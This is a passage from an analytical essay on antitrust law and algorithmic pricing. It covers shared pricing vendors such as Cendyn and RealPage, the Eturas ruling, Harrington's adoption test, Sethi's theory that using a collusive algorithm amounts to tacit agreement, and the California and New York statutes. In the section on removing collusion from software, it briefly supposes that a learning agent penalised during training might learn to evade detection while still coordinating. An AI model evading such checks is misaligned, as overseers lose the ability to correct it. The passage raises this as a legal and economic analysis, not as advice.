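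Neither court decided what had happened. Under *Twombly*, plaintiffs at this stage need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and judges assume those facts are true. The Third Circuit said it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Las Vegas case in April 2026. The Atlantic City case went back to the trial court, where the guests will have to support their allegations with evidence. In August 2026, Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to ask for Supreme Court review, but noted that the Court generally prefers cases with fully developed facts.

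If Cendyn's records show that it priced each hotel's rooms using only that hotel's data and public rates, the Atlantic City case will look much more like the Las Vegas one. If they show that it pooled the hotels' data, the guests will still have to meet the *Valspar* standard, but they will have better evidence than the paint company had. *Valspar* gives sharing confidential prices as an example of conduct that interdependence may not explain.

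### Rents and the federal settlement

Trial courts have also split over other vendors. Arnold & Porter lists a 2023 decision in Tennessee that let tenants pursue claims against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and a March 2026 decision in Illinois that dismissed a case against the technology company Amadeus. In December 2024, a Seattle judge refused to dismiss *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, another rent case, and held that the tenants could claim a per se violation. A complaint filed in California in June 2026 concerns petrol stations.

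The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled with it in November 2025. Daniel Glad, the Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, summarised the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state. It must also accept a monitor and help the Department with its continuing case against the landlords.

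The settlement lets competing landlords keep using the same vendor but aims to stop them from learning each other's current rents through the software. That kind of information sharing separates the Atlantic City allegations from the Las Vegas ones. The settlement doesn't establish that the landlords had agreed on anything.

### When the hub is a language model

Later in the speech, Glad discussed what would prove an agreement when competitors use the same AI model. He gave an example, but said he was not announcing a theory on which the Department would bring charges. In the example, two competitors feed confidential price or capacity data into the same model, and both follow the prices it recommends. If each understood that its data would shape the recommendations the other received and relied on, the antitrust analysis would start from that understanding, which could be enough to prove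 an agreement with the right evidence.

He added that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. Competitors who know this and enter confidential data could therefore turn an ordinary model into a hub.

This second example is much weaker than the first. Cendyn's software allegedly used competitors' current data to set that night's room rates. A general model trained on millions of users' inputs might learn nothing usable from one hotel's prices, and those prices would be out of date by the time a new version appeared. A plaintiff would also have to show that the firms knew about the training terms and expected their data to affect each other's recommendations, and a clause that nobody read would be poor evidence of either.

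Glad looks for intent in the people at the firm, specifically in their choice to feed data into a system and depend on its output. The Singapore judges took a similar approach when they looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. This approach works well when managers decide to share data, but a court using it would find no common intent when two managers separately buy learning agents and share nothing.

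He also expects software to leave more evidence than conversations do, because it logs queries and timestamps changes to settings. The engineers, data scientists and salespeople who worked on a product may also know how it was meant to work. They have had a financial reason to come forward since January 2026, when the Department paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million. This evidence could show why a vendor pooled data and what it told its customers. It would be less useful in a case involving two separate agents, because the engineers at each company might know nothing about the other's product.

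### A message on a booking system

In 2016, the European Union's Court of Justice considered what firms accept by staying silent after receiving a message from a shared system (EU Law Radar, *Case C-74/14, Eturas*). Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used on their own websites. In August 2009, its director emailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on lowering the online discount from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent.

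Two days later, the system's administrator sent a message to at least two agencies through the system's internal mail. It said that, after considering the agencies' views, Eturas would cap online discounts at 3 percent from two o'clock that afternoon, and that the cap would help preserve commissions and "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still give customers a bigger discount, but they had to take extra technical steps.

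The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in an unlawful practice. It reasoned that agencies that had not objected could assume all the others would also apply the cap. Some agencies said they had never read the message, and others said they had made no sales through the system.

The Court of Justice did not accept that sending the message was enough, and K&L Gates explains that it relied on the presumption of innocence. But a travel agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, according to the ruling in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* entry on the case. The travel agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the practice, reporting it to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as proof that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

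An agency that didn't know which competitors had received the message could not easily distance itself from it in front of them. Chilling Competition (2016), a competition-law blog, notes that the Court therefore accepted a clear objection to the administrator as enough. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought that ignoring the message or telling staff not to follow it would not have been enough.

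The reasoning resembles *Day v. Caton*, in which Caton knew what his neighbour expected and could easily have objected to the wall. In both cases, earlier events gave the silence its meaning. The agencies' message set out a plan, gave the reason for it, and made clear that it also applied to competitors.

Two learning agents charging a high price provide no message like the one in *Eturas*. If A's manager says nothing while A's software matches B's prices, the manager has received no proposal to accept by staying silent. Even if there were a proposal, an American court would not have to draw the same inference, because *Eturas* concerns a concerted practice, which is a broader concept than an agreement under section 1.

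### What prices reveal about adoption

Even when there is no message, prices may show whether competitors decided together to adopt a vendor's software. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) starts from the difficulty of applying a usual plus factor, conduct that would be unprofitable for a firm acting alone. Raising a price can suggest an agreement because it is often unprofitable to do alone, but adopting better pricing software can be profitable whatever competitors do, so adoption by itself is not evidence of an agreement.

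The test measures how adopters' average price changes as more firms adopt the software. If firms adopted it independently, that price should stay the same. If they agreed to adopt it, the price should rise with the share of firms using the software, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms.

It may seem that a vendor would always want to raise its customers' prices. A simplified version of Harrington's model shows why it might not. Suppose a town has many similar hotels with no cost per room. On an average night, a hotel that charges p dollars sells

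120 − 2p + P

rooms, where P is the average price at the other hotels. If every hotel sets its own best price, they all charge $40 and earn $3,200.

Suppose a vendor's software recommends $60 to every hotel. Each hotel that follows it sells 60 rooms and earns $3,600. But a hotel that refuses the software can charge $45 while the others charge $60, sell 90 rooms and earn $4,050. A hotel deciding for itself would therefore pay for software that raises prices on busy nights and lowers them on quiet ones, which can leave the average at $40, but not for software that raises its average price.

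If the hotels decide together, they compare $3,600 with the $3,200 they would all earn without the software, and $60 looks attractive. The table shows average prices in each case, assuming that hotels without the software charge whatever price is best for them.

| Hotels using the software | Adopters' price if they decided independently | Adopters' price if they agreed | Other hotels' price if adopters agreed |
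|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Half | $40 | $46.80 | $41 |
| All | $40 | $60 | none left |

An analyst can run the test without access to the software or a record of what anyone said, but must hold everything else constant. If hotels tend to buy the software when tourism is growing, adoption and prices will rise together without any agreement. The same can happen when costs are rising. Hotels that adopt the software may also be more luxurious than those that don't, and so charge more anyway.

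Comparing adopters with other hotels in the same town helps account for shared causes such as tourism, but it can still mislead if the data cover only good years. Harrington quotes a study of apartment buildings by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, which found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms and lowered them in busts. An analyst who looked only at a boom would see adopters charging more than everyone else and might wrongly conclude that they had agreed. The study also found that wider use of the software could raise rents for adopters and non-adopters alike, which is harder to explain by better forecasting.

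The model assumes many small competitors, which suits apartment owners better than a few casino hotels. It also assumes that software responds only to demand. Learning agents that respond to each other's prices might charge more as more firms adopt them, even if every firm adopted independently. Harrington says in a separate article, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its customers' support or knowledge. A positive result could then reflect the vendor's choice rather than an agreement among its customers.

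Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data company retained him after he had begun the study. He presents the test as a plus factor, and Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of the research, suggests using the test alongside other evidence. That seems right, because the test can add to evidence of contact between competitors but is too easily confounded to replace it.

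### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is the study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. According to its abstract, which Harrington quotes, margins in areas with two or three stations rose only if every station there adopted pricing software. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor.

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better or cutting costs, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. This suggests that the software raised margins at least partly by weakening competition.

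Confounding is still possible. Two neighbouring stations might both buy pricing software because a new road has brought more traffic, and the traffic could raise their margins even without the software. A comparison with areas where just one station bought it is useful only if those areas were otherwise similar.

Even if the software caused the increase, it could have done so in several ways. The stations might have agreed to adopt it. The vendor might have designed it to keep prices up when competitors used it. Or each station might have bought it independently, after which the programs learned to respond to each other's prices. All three would raise margins only where every station adopted it, so the results are good evidence that the software weakened competition, but they do little to show that anyone agreed to weaken it.

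### From shared software to two separate agents

Suppose sellers A and B give confidential data to the same vendor's software, and each knows that the other uses it and that it pools their data. Both nearly always charge the high price it recommends. This is roughly the Atlantic City case as the guests describe it. A would earn only 2 if it charged the high price alone, so the fact that it follows the recommendation suggests that it expects B to follow too. Supplying the data also helps to show that A has joined a common plan. A court could reasonably infer an agreement, though A and B could answer that they wanted better forecasts.

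If the vendor instead prices each seller's product without pooling data, using only that seller's data and public information, the case is more like the Las Vegas one. A may still expect B to charge the high price because it knows B gets advice from the same software, but that is only a prediction. The inference of agreement is much weaker unless there is other evidence, such as the vendor telling both sellers that the software will raise prices if both adopt it. Sethi denies that an unlawful agreement requires non-public information, but the Third Circuit distinguished Cendyn's software from shared spreadsheets partly because the guests had alleged an exchange of non-public information.

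Next, suppose A and B buy from different vendors but know that they both use pricing agents. No hub carries data or messages between them. The price-adoption test no longer applies either, because its evidence of agreement is how a single vendor designs software for competing customers. If the managers also know that their agents punish price cuts, the managers are in the same position as the steel-rail makers who feared a price war. A court could infer interdependent pricing, which is lawful.

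If the managers don't know about each other's agents, A and B are again just two programs that learned separately to charge the high price. A forced price cut could still prove that the programs coordinate. But the Third Circuit inferred an agreement largely from what each hotel allegedly understood about the others, and these managers have no such understanding.

Without that knowledge, the case would have been much weaker, even with the same vendor and pooled data. If a vendor secretly combined A's and B's data and recommended high prices to both, customers would overpay, but neither seller would know it was part of a plan. Each would be like a travel agency that never opened the message from Eturas. A plaintiff might have a claim against the vendor, but would need other evidence, such as a phone call between the managers, to show that A and B had agreed.

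## Whether a choice of algorithm can take the place of communication

When two separately built learning agents keep prices high, a plaintiff has no phone call, message or shared vendor to point to. Sethi argues that the plaintiff doesn't need any of these, because using a collusive pricing algorithm is itself evidence of a tacit agreement, even if nobody at the firm wanted prices to rise.

The argument runs as follows:

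1. Courts tolerate interdependent pricing only because it is hard to prove and hard to remedy.
2. Experts can test a pricing algorithm, so it is possible to prove what strategy it follows.
3. A firm can remove what makes an algorithm collusive without losing what makes it efficient, so courts have a remedy.
4. Using a collusive algorithm is therefore an avoidable act, which turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement.

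### Counting the cost of mistakes

An agreement breaks section 1 only if it restrains trade unreasonably. Tacit collusion is usually considered lawful because there is no agreement. Sethi says instead that the firms do act together, but that the restraint is reasonable because trying to stop it would do more harm than good. A court that punished parallel prices would sometimes punish firms that were only responding to the same costs. To stop the firms that were coordinating, it would have to hide prices from the public or set them itself.

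An invented example shows how software could change this. Suppose prices move together in 100 markets. Sellers coordinate in 20 of them, which costs customers $10 million per market. In the other 80, punishing the sellers would cost $5 million per market in lost competition. The table compares three rules, assuming the courts' remedy works and a test of the sellers' software catches 90 percent of coordination with a 2 percent false-alarm rate.

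| Rule | Cost of missed coordination | Cost of punishing innocent sellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all parallel pricing | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Forbid all parallel pricing | $0 | $400 million | $400 million |
| Forbid it only if the software fails the test | $20 million | $8 million | $28 million |

Forbidding the conduct that the test detects does far less harm than either tolerating coordination or forbidding parallel pricing. If the test is not available, tolerating coordination does less harm than forbidding parallel pricing.

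But in two decisions that Sethi quotes, the Third Circuit gave two reasons for tolerating interdependent pricing: courts can't remedy it, and it isn't an "agreement" within the meaning of the Sherman Act. Better tests and remedies would address only the first reason.

Sethi replies that the courts' definitions of agreement, such as "meeting of minds", already fit firms that follow each other's prices. Posner and Turner both accepted that the word "agreement" could cover this conduct, though they disagreed about what the law should do. Sethi's reply is fair for people like the steel-rail makers, but it doesn't apply to sellers A and B if neither manager knows that there is a second learning agent.

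### Binoculars and a man named Bob

Ohlhausen (2017), in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, defends the existing rule with the example of a desert town in 1970 with three petrol stations. Every Monday at six in the morning, one owner raises the price on his sign by five cents, and at ten he lowers it again. If the other owners eventually follow him and all three keep the higher price, they have broken no law, because there is no sensible remedy for watching a competitor's sign.

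If the owners buy binoculars to read each other's signs, they can coordinate more easily, but antitrust law doesn't ban binoculars. Ohlhausen thinks a firm's own pricing algorithm is the same kind of tool.

The Third Circuit quoted the test of replacing "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". That test comes later in the speech and concerns a shared vendor, but Sethi treats it as a test for algorithms in general. For separate agents, the question would be whether firm A could employ Bob to set its prices while firm B employed somebody else, with each watching the other's prices and cutting its own in response to cuts. Both firms could lawfully do that, so the test favours them.

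Sethi answers that binoculars only gather information. They are as useful for undercutting a rival as for following one, so banning them would prevent both. An algorithm also contains a rule for using the information, and experts can find out what the rule is. This answers the binoculars argument well, and it also exposes a weakness in the Bob test, because a court can't run tests on a copy of Bob or order him to forget what B charged. These differences affect how easily a court can detect and stop coordination, but they don't make the program's conduct any more of an agreement than Bob's was.

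### What the tests would catch

One of Sethi's examples suggests that searching a fixed-rule agent's code for a link to a rival's price would also flag agents that aren't colluding. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program charged 1.27059 times the other's price from the day before, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

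Each program's price depended on the other's, but neither program rewarded or punished anyone, and neither seller could profit from a textbook at that price. Sethi calls the example far-fetched but says the mechanism is common, since Amazon, Walmart and eBay all offer sellers tools that set a price relative to a competitor's. A small shop that uses such a tool may only want to avoid being undercut.

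Sethi proposes giving that shop a "quick look", a shortened review in which a failed test creates a strong presumption of harm. The shop could then offer a justification, and the plaintiff could answer that the shop could have had the same benefit in a less harmful way.

A private plaintiff also has to satisfy *Twombly* before it can demand the software. The tests are more useful to an agency that can examine the software during an investigation.

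### Taking the collusion out of the software

Sethi relies on Harrington's statement that collusive and efficient properties seem quite distinct to support the claim that they are separable. Sethi's quotation leaves out that Harrington calls this "a first cut" and says that nobody can draw conclusions without a rigorous study.

Harrington argues that learning software can help a firm estimate demand, find its best price, react quickly to changes and tailor prices to individual customers. Some of these uses can also make coordination harder, because random price experiments improve demand estimates but tend to disrupt coordination, and personalised prices are harder for rivals to monitor.

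Quick reactions, however, can help sustain a high price because they also make punishment faster. Suppose A and B value a unit of profit next week at half of one today. If they change prices once a week, their discount factor of 0.5 is below the 5/9 threshold, so the grim trigger can't sustain the high price. If their agents change prices daily, the same patience gives a daily discount factor of about 0.91, and the grim trigger can easily sustain it. Software that responds to a shortage within a day can respond to a rival's price cut just as fast, and Sethi lists speed among the reasons that algorithms make collusion easier.

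Sethi suggests removing rivals' past prices from a learning agent's memory, so that every period resembles a market that opens only once. The idea draws on Calvano and colleagues, whose agents could not punish price cuts when they had no memory. But Sethi would still let an agent respond to a rival's "current or recent prices", and the coordinating agents in that study remembered only the previous period, which is also enough memory for the grim trigger. The exception would therefore allow the strategies the rule is meant to prevent. Without the exception, A's agent couldn't respond to a discount B had offered the day before, and customers would lose an ordinary benefit of competition.

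Deleting B's price may not remove the information. If A priced high last week, a profit of 10 means that B also priced high, and a profit of 2 means that B priced low. An agent that remembers only its own price and profit can therefore work out what B did. Real profits are noisier, but a sudden fall in sales is still some evidence of what competitors did. Harrington describes a similar problem with discrimination, where a model that receives no data on race may still infer it from a person's address, income and education.

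Under another definition in Harrington, an agent is not collusive if the price it recommends doesn't depend on rivals responding in a particular way. This suggests a better restriction, under which A's agent could use B's past prices to forecast B's next price but would have to use the same forecast for every price A might charge. In the two-price market, it would then always price low. It could still adjust its price to costs and demand, and match a discount.

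This would work for software that makes a separate forecast. A Q-learning agent doesn't make one, because each estimate in its table mixes customers' reactions with the rival's. An engineer who wanted to remove only the rival's reactions would have to build a different kind of agent.

Sethi also suggests reducing a learning agent's reward during training whenever its strategy looks like a reward-and-punishment scheme. This requires detecting such schemes during training, and the agent might learn to evade detection while still coordinating.

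The claim of separability is much more convincing when someone added the component on purpose. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Amazon turned its Project Nessie algorithm on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, so it could evidently sell without the algorithm. Nobody has yet shown that an engineer could remove coordination from a learning agent as cleanly.

### Acts that reach a rival

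In the standard examples of avoidable acts, the firm conveyed information to its rivals. Foley spoke to competitors over dinner, and the airlines filed fares that their competitors' computers could read. A firm that installs a learning agent on its own servers doesn't tell its rivals anything by doing so.

Sethi replies that antitrust liability depends on substance, not form. In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company can't conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, even if they expressly agree on prices, because they were never independent competitors. Sethi reasons that if a formal agreement isn't always enough for liability, formally separate decisions shouldn't always be a defence. Two agents that respond to each other are in effect setting prices together.

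The conclusion doesn't follow from *Copperweld*, which excludes some joint decisions from section 1 but doesn't extend the section to any separate ones. In a passage that Sethi quotes in a note, the Court says that Congress exempted unilateral conduct. Sethi also cites *Interstate Circuit* for the point that a conspiracy can form without simultaneous action, but each distributor in that case had received a letter naming the others.

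Project Nessie shows why the lack of a second party matters. As Sethi describes the Commission's complaint, the program predicted whether the cheapest rival store would follow an Amazon price increase. If it predicted that the store would, Amazon raised its price, and the program reversed the increase if the store didn't follow. Sethi would call this a tacit agreement, but the only possible other party was the rival store. If the store used price-matching software, Sethi would treat that as collusive too. But if an employee at the store matched the price by hand, the store was engaged in lawful conscious parallelism, and there was no second party to the agreement.

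Gal (2019), in *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements*, better explains how an algorithm could be an act towards a rival. Gal calls algorithms "recipes for future action" and argues that they create communication, because one program can work out how another will respond, sometimes before either has changed a price. A firm could also encode its program so that only selected readers can understand it.

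Suppose A published code containing the rule "price high while B does, and price low for two weeks after any cut", in a form that B's software could read but customers couldn't. This would be a lot like the airlines' footnote codes, and if B then acted on it, it would probably satisfy Page's definition of a tacit agreement. But this depends on B's software being able to read the code, and it can't read a private table of profit estimates.

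Gal's version is also narrower than Sethi's. In the passages that Sethi quotes, Gal calls the design and use of some algorithms "an avoidable and intentional act", but would not find an agreement where algorithms merely copy lawful human conduct. The intention can come from the programmer who designs the software to coordinate and the firm that chooses to use it. One part of a later article, Gal (2023), is headed "Algorithmic coordination is not illegal".

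One of Gal's proposed plus factors, that competitors knowingly choose similar algorithms when better ones are available, does help to show an agreement. Each competitor is giving something up, which makes more sense if the others have agreed to do the same. But it is hard to tell which algorithm is better. When doctors and hospitals made a claim of this kind about health insurers that used MultiPlan's software, the court found it the least convincing of their plus factors.

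### Liability without intent

Harrington and Sethi both use Searle's Chinese Room to argue that pricing programs don't understand anything. Harrington concludes that there is no agreement, while Sethi concludes that section 1 doesn't require anyone to have understanding or intent.

Cases in which good motives were no defence support this. In *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918), Justice Brandeis wrote that a good intention won't save a harmful restraint, and that intent matters because it helps a court predict effects. In a 1990 case, lawyers had jointly refused to take cases until their fees went up, and they lost even though they claimed to be acting for a good cause.

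But in both cases the defendants had plainly acted together, and the dispute was about whether the restraint was lawful. Sethi also relies on a passage in *United States v. Microsoft* about the conduct of a single monopolist. None of these cases shows that a court can find an agreement when neither side knew about the other. The law can disregard whether a defendant intended to harm customers and still require that it intended to take part in a common plan, as *Monsanto*'s "conscious commitment" does.

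Sethi's other reason is practical. Firms already answer for what their employees do, which is why they pay for compliance programmes. If they also had to answer for their pricing software, they would test it before using it. This is a strong argument for making firms responsible, and may be the best in the article, but it doesn't depend on there being an agreement. It could apply equally to a single firm whose software harmed customers without a rival's help.

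### A finding of fact or a choice of policy

The calculation about 100 markets depends on how much harm coordination does, how accurate the tests are and how well the remedy works, but not on whether any sellers agreed. Suppose an engineer finds a cheaper way to make A's agent compete. Under Sethi's theory, the case for calling A's conduct a tacit agreement becomes stronger, even though A is no more likely to have agreed to anything with B.

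This makes the theory closer to a contract implied in law than to one implied in fact. Sethi comes close to saying this by quoting the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who thinks the question is less whether minds met in the contract sense than whether the law should suppress the behaviour. A duty not to use collusive software could be sensible, but like the log owner's debt in *Woods v. Ayres*, it wouldn't be evidence of an agreement.

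Sethi can fairly answer that policy has always influenced where courts draw this line. Turner's doubts about a remedy are a policy argument, and Page's definition of tacit agreement also depends partly on whether the conduct benefits customers. If judges excluded tacit collusion from section 1 partly for practical reasons, they could reconsider the exclusion when those reasons weaken. But Page also requires communication between the firms. Dropping that requirement would change what "agreement" covers, and a judge who did so should say so instead of presenting the change as an inference from the evidence.

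In a 2025 article that Sethi cites, David Fisher makes a more cautious case for reviving tacit agreement. Courts have found tacit agreements when firms communicated, shared information or did something else that a judge could order them to stop. Fisher asks whether judges could likewise stop competitors from using a shared algorithm to manage their prices. That is a smaller change, because the competitors have all dealt with the same vendor. It doesn't obviously extend to A and B, who have no vendor in common.

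Fisher also objects that courts demand so much proof partly because they assume cartels are unstable. If software makes high prices more stable, that assumption looks less plausible and collusion that courts miss does more damage, which strengthens the case for a new rule. But if software can also keep prices high without any agreement, high prices are weaker evidence that firms agreed.

### Prohibiting the algorithm instead

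A legislature or agency could avoid the question of agreement by regulating what each firm's software does. The table compares several ways to do this, most of which already exist in some form.

| Route | What makes the conduct unlawful | Separate learning agents that never communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington's proposed ban | The algorithm has a prohibited property | Covered, if the property is on the list |
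| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | An unfair method of competition | Covered only with further evidence, such as bad intent |
| California's 2025 law | A common pricing algorithm used in a conspiracy or with coercion | Not covered by the new prohibitions |
| New York's 2025 law | Software that coordinates residential rents | Doubtful, and only for landlords |

Harrington would prohibit pricing algorithms with specified properties that support supracompetitive prices. Each firm would be responsible for its own software, regardless of what its managers understood or whether its rival used anything similar. A firm could comply by having its agent regularly test itself for the prohibited properties.

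The ban would fit A and B better than any theory of agreement does. Its weakness is that nobody has written the list of properties it would prohibit. Harrington admits that if every property useful for collusion also made pricing more efficient, any list would either catch almost nothing or discourage competition. The ban might also have to let firms justify their software, depending on what research shows. Gal and Padilla argue more generally that sophisticated algorithms warrant changes to some legal presumptions, including some new prohibitions.

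Harrington notes that the Federal Trade Commission has mostly used section 5 of the FTC Act, which doesn't require an agreement, against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In a law review note on reviving section 5, Mazumdar (2020) proposes that the agency treat algorithms as public announcements, then look for market conditions that favour collusion and for plus factors. Her approach would therefore rely on much of the same evidence that courts already struggle to interpret.

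The main obstacle is *Ethyl* (1984), in which a federal appeal court set aside the Commission's order against makers of petrol additives. The court wrote that an oligopoly is a condition, not a "method". Without a tacit agreement, the Commission needs some sign of oppressiveness, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of an independent business reason for the conduct.

In September 2024, a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss the Project Nessie claim, which allowed it to go ahead but did not decide its merits. According to Sethi, the judge treated the algorithm as Amazon's unilateral practice and relied on the Commission's allegations of anticompetitive intent. Those allegations were unusually detailed, including that Amazon made more than $1 billion from Nessie between 2016 and 2018 and switched it off when regulators were paying attention.

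Two managers who bought learning agents and asked them to maximise profit have given the Commission nothing like that. They also have an obvious business reason for wanting better prices. The case would be stronger against a manager who kept using an agent because test results showed that it punished price cuts.

Sethi thinks *Ethyl*'s intent requirement doesn't matter, because it applies only when there is no tacit agreement, and using a collusive algorithm already amounts to one. But whether using such an algorithm amounts to tacit agreement is the point in dispute, and Sethi assumes it. Sethi's stronger objection is that section 5 leaves enforcement to a single agency, when private plaintiffs brought most of the early cases about pricing algorithms.

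California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody else to adopt the price it recommends. The term means a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices.

Two agents built by different companies are not a common algorithm in any ordinary sense. Two sellers that use the same language model might come closer, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. The law also provides that a complaint under the state's antitrust statute need only make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This could help a plaintiff reach the stage at which experts examine the software, although it doesn't change what the plaintiff must eventually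 prove.

New York's law goes further, though it covers only residential rents. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that performs a "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. The legislature has expressly done what Sethi asks judges to do, which is to treat a choice of software as an agreement.

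The law's obvious target is shared products like RealPage's. Whether the law as enacted also covers a landlord's own agent depends on what it means to collect information "from" other landlords. If copying their advertised rents from public websites counts, the law could cover two landlords who use separate agents and never communicate. In its lawsuit, RealPage similarly argued that the law was so broad it could apply to setting rents with Microsoft Excel. A 2026 ruling went against part of the law.

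Customers may also be able to weaken coordination without a new law. Gal suggests that software acting for many buyers could combine their purchases into larger, less frequent orders, which would make undercutting more tempting. If A and B's customers bought six weeks' supply at a time, a seller that undercut would win six weeks of sales before its rival could respond. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, profit six weeks away is worth about 0.53 of the same profit today, just below the 5/9 threshold, so the grim trigger would no longer sustain the price.
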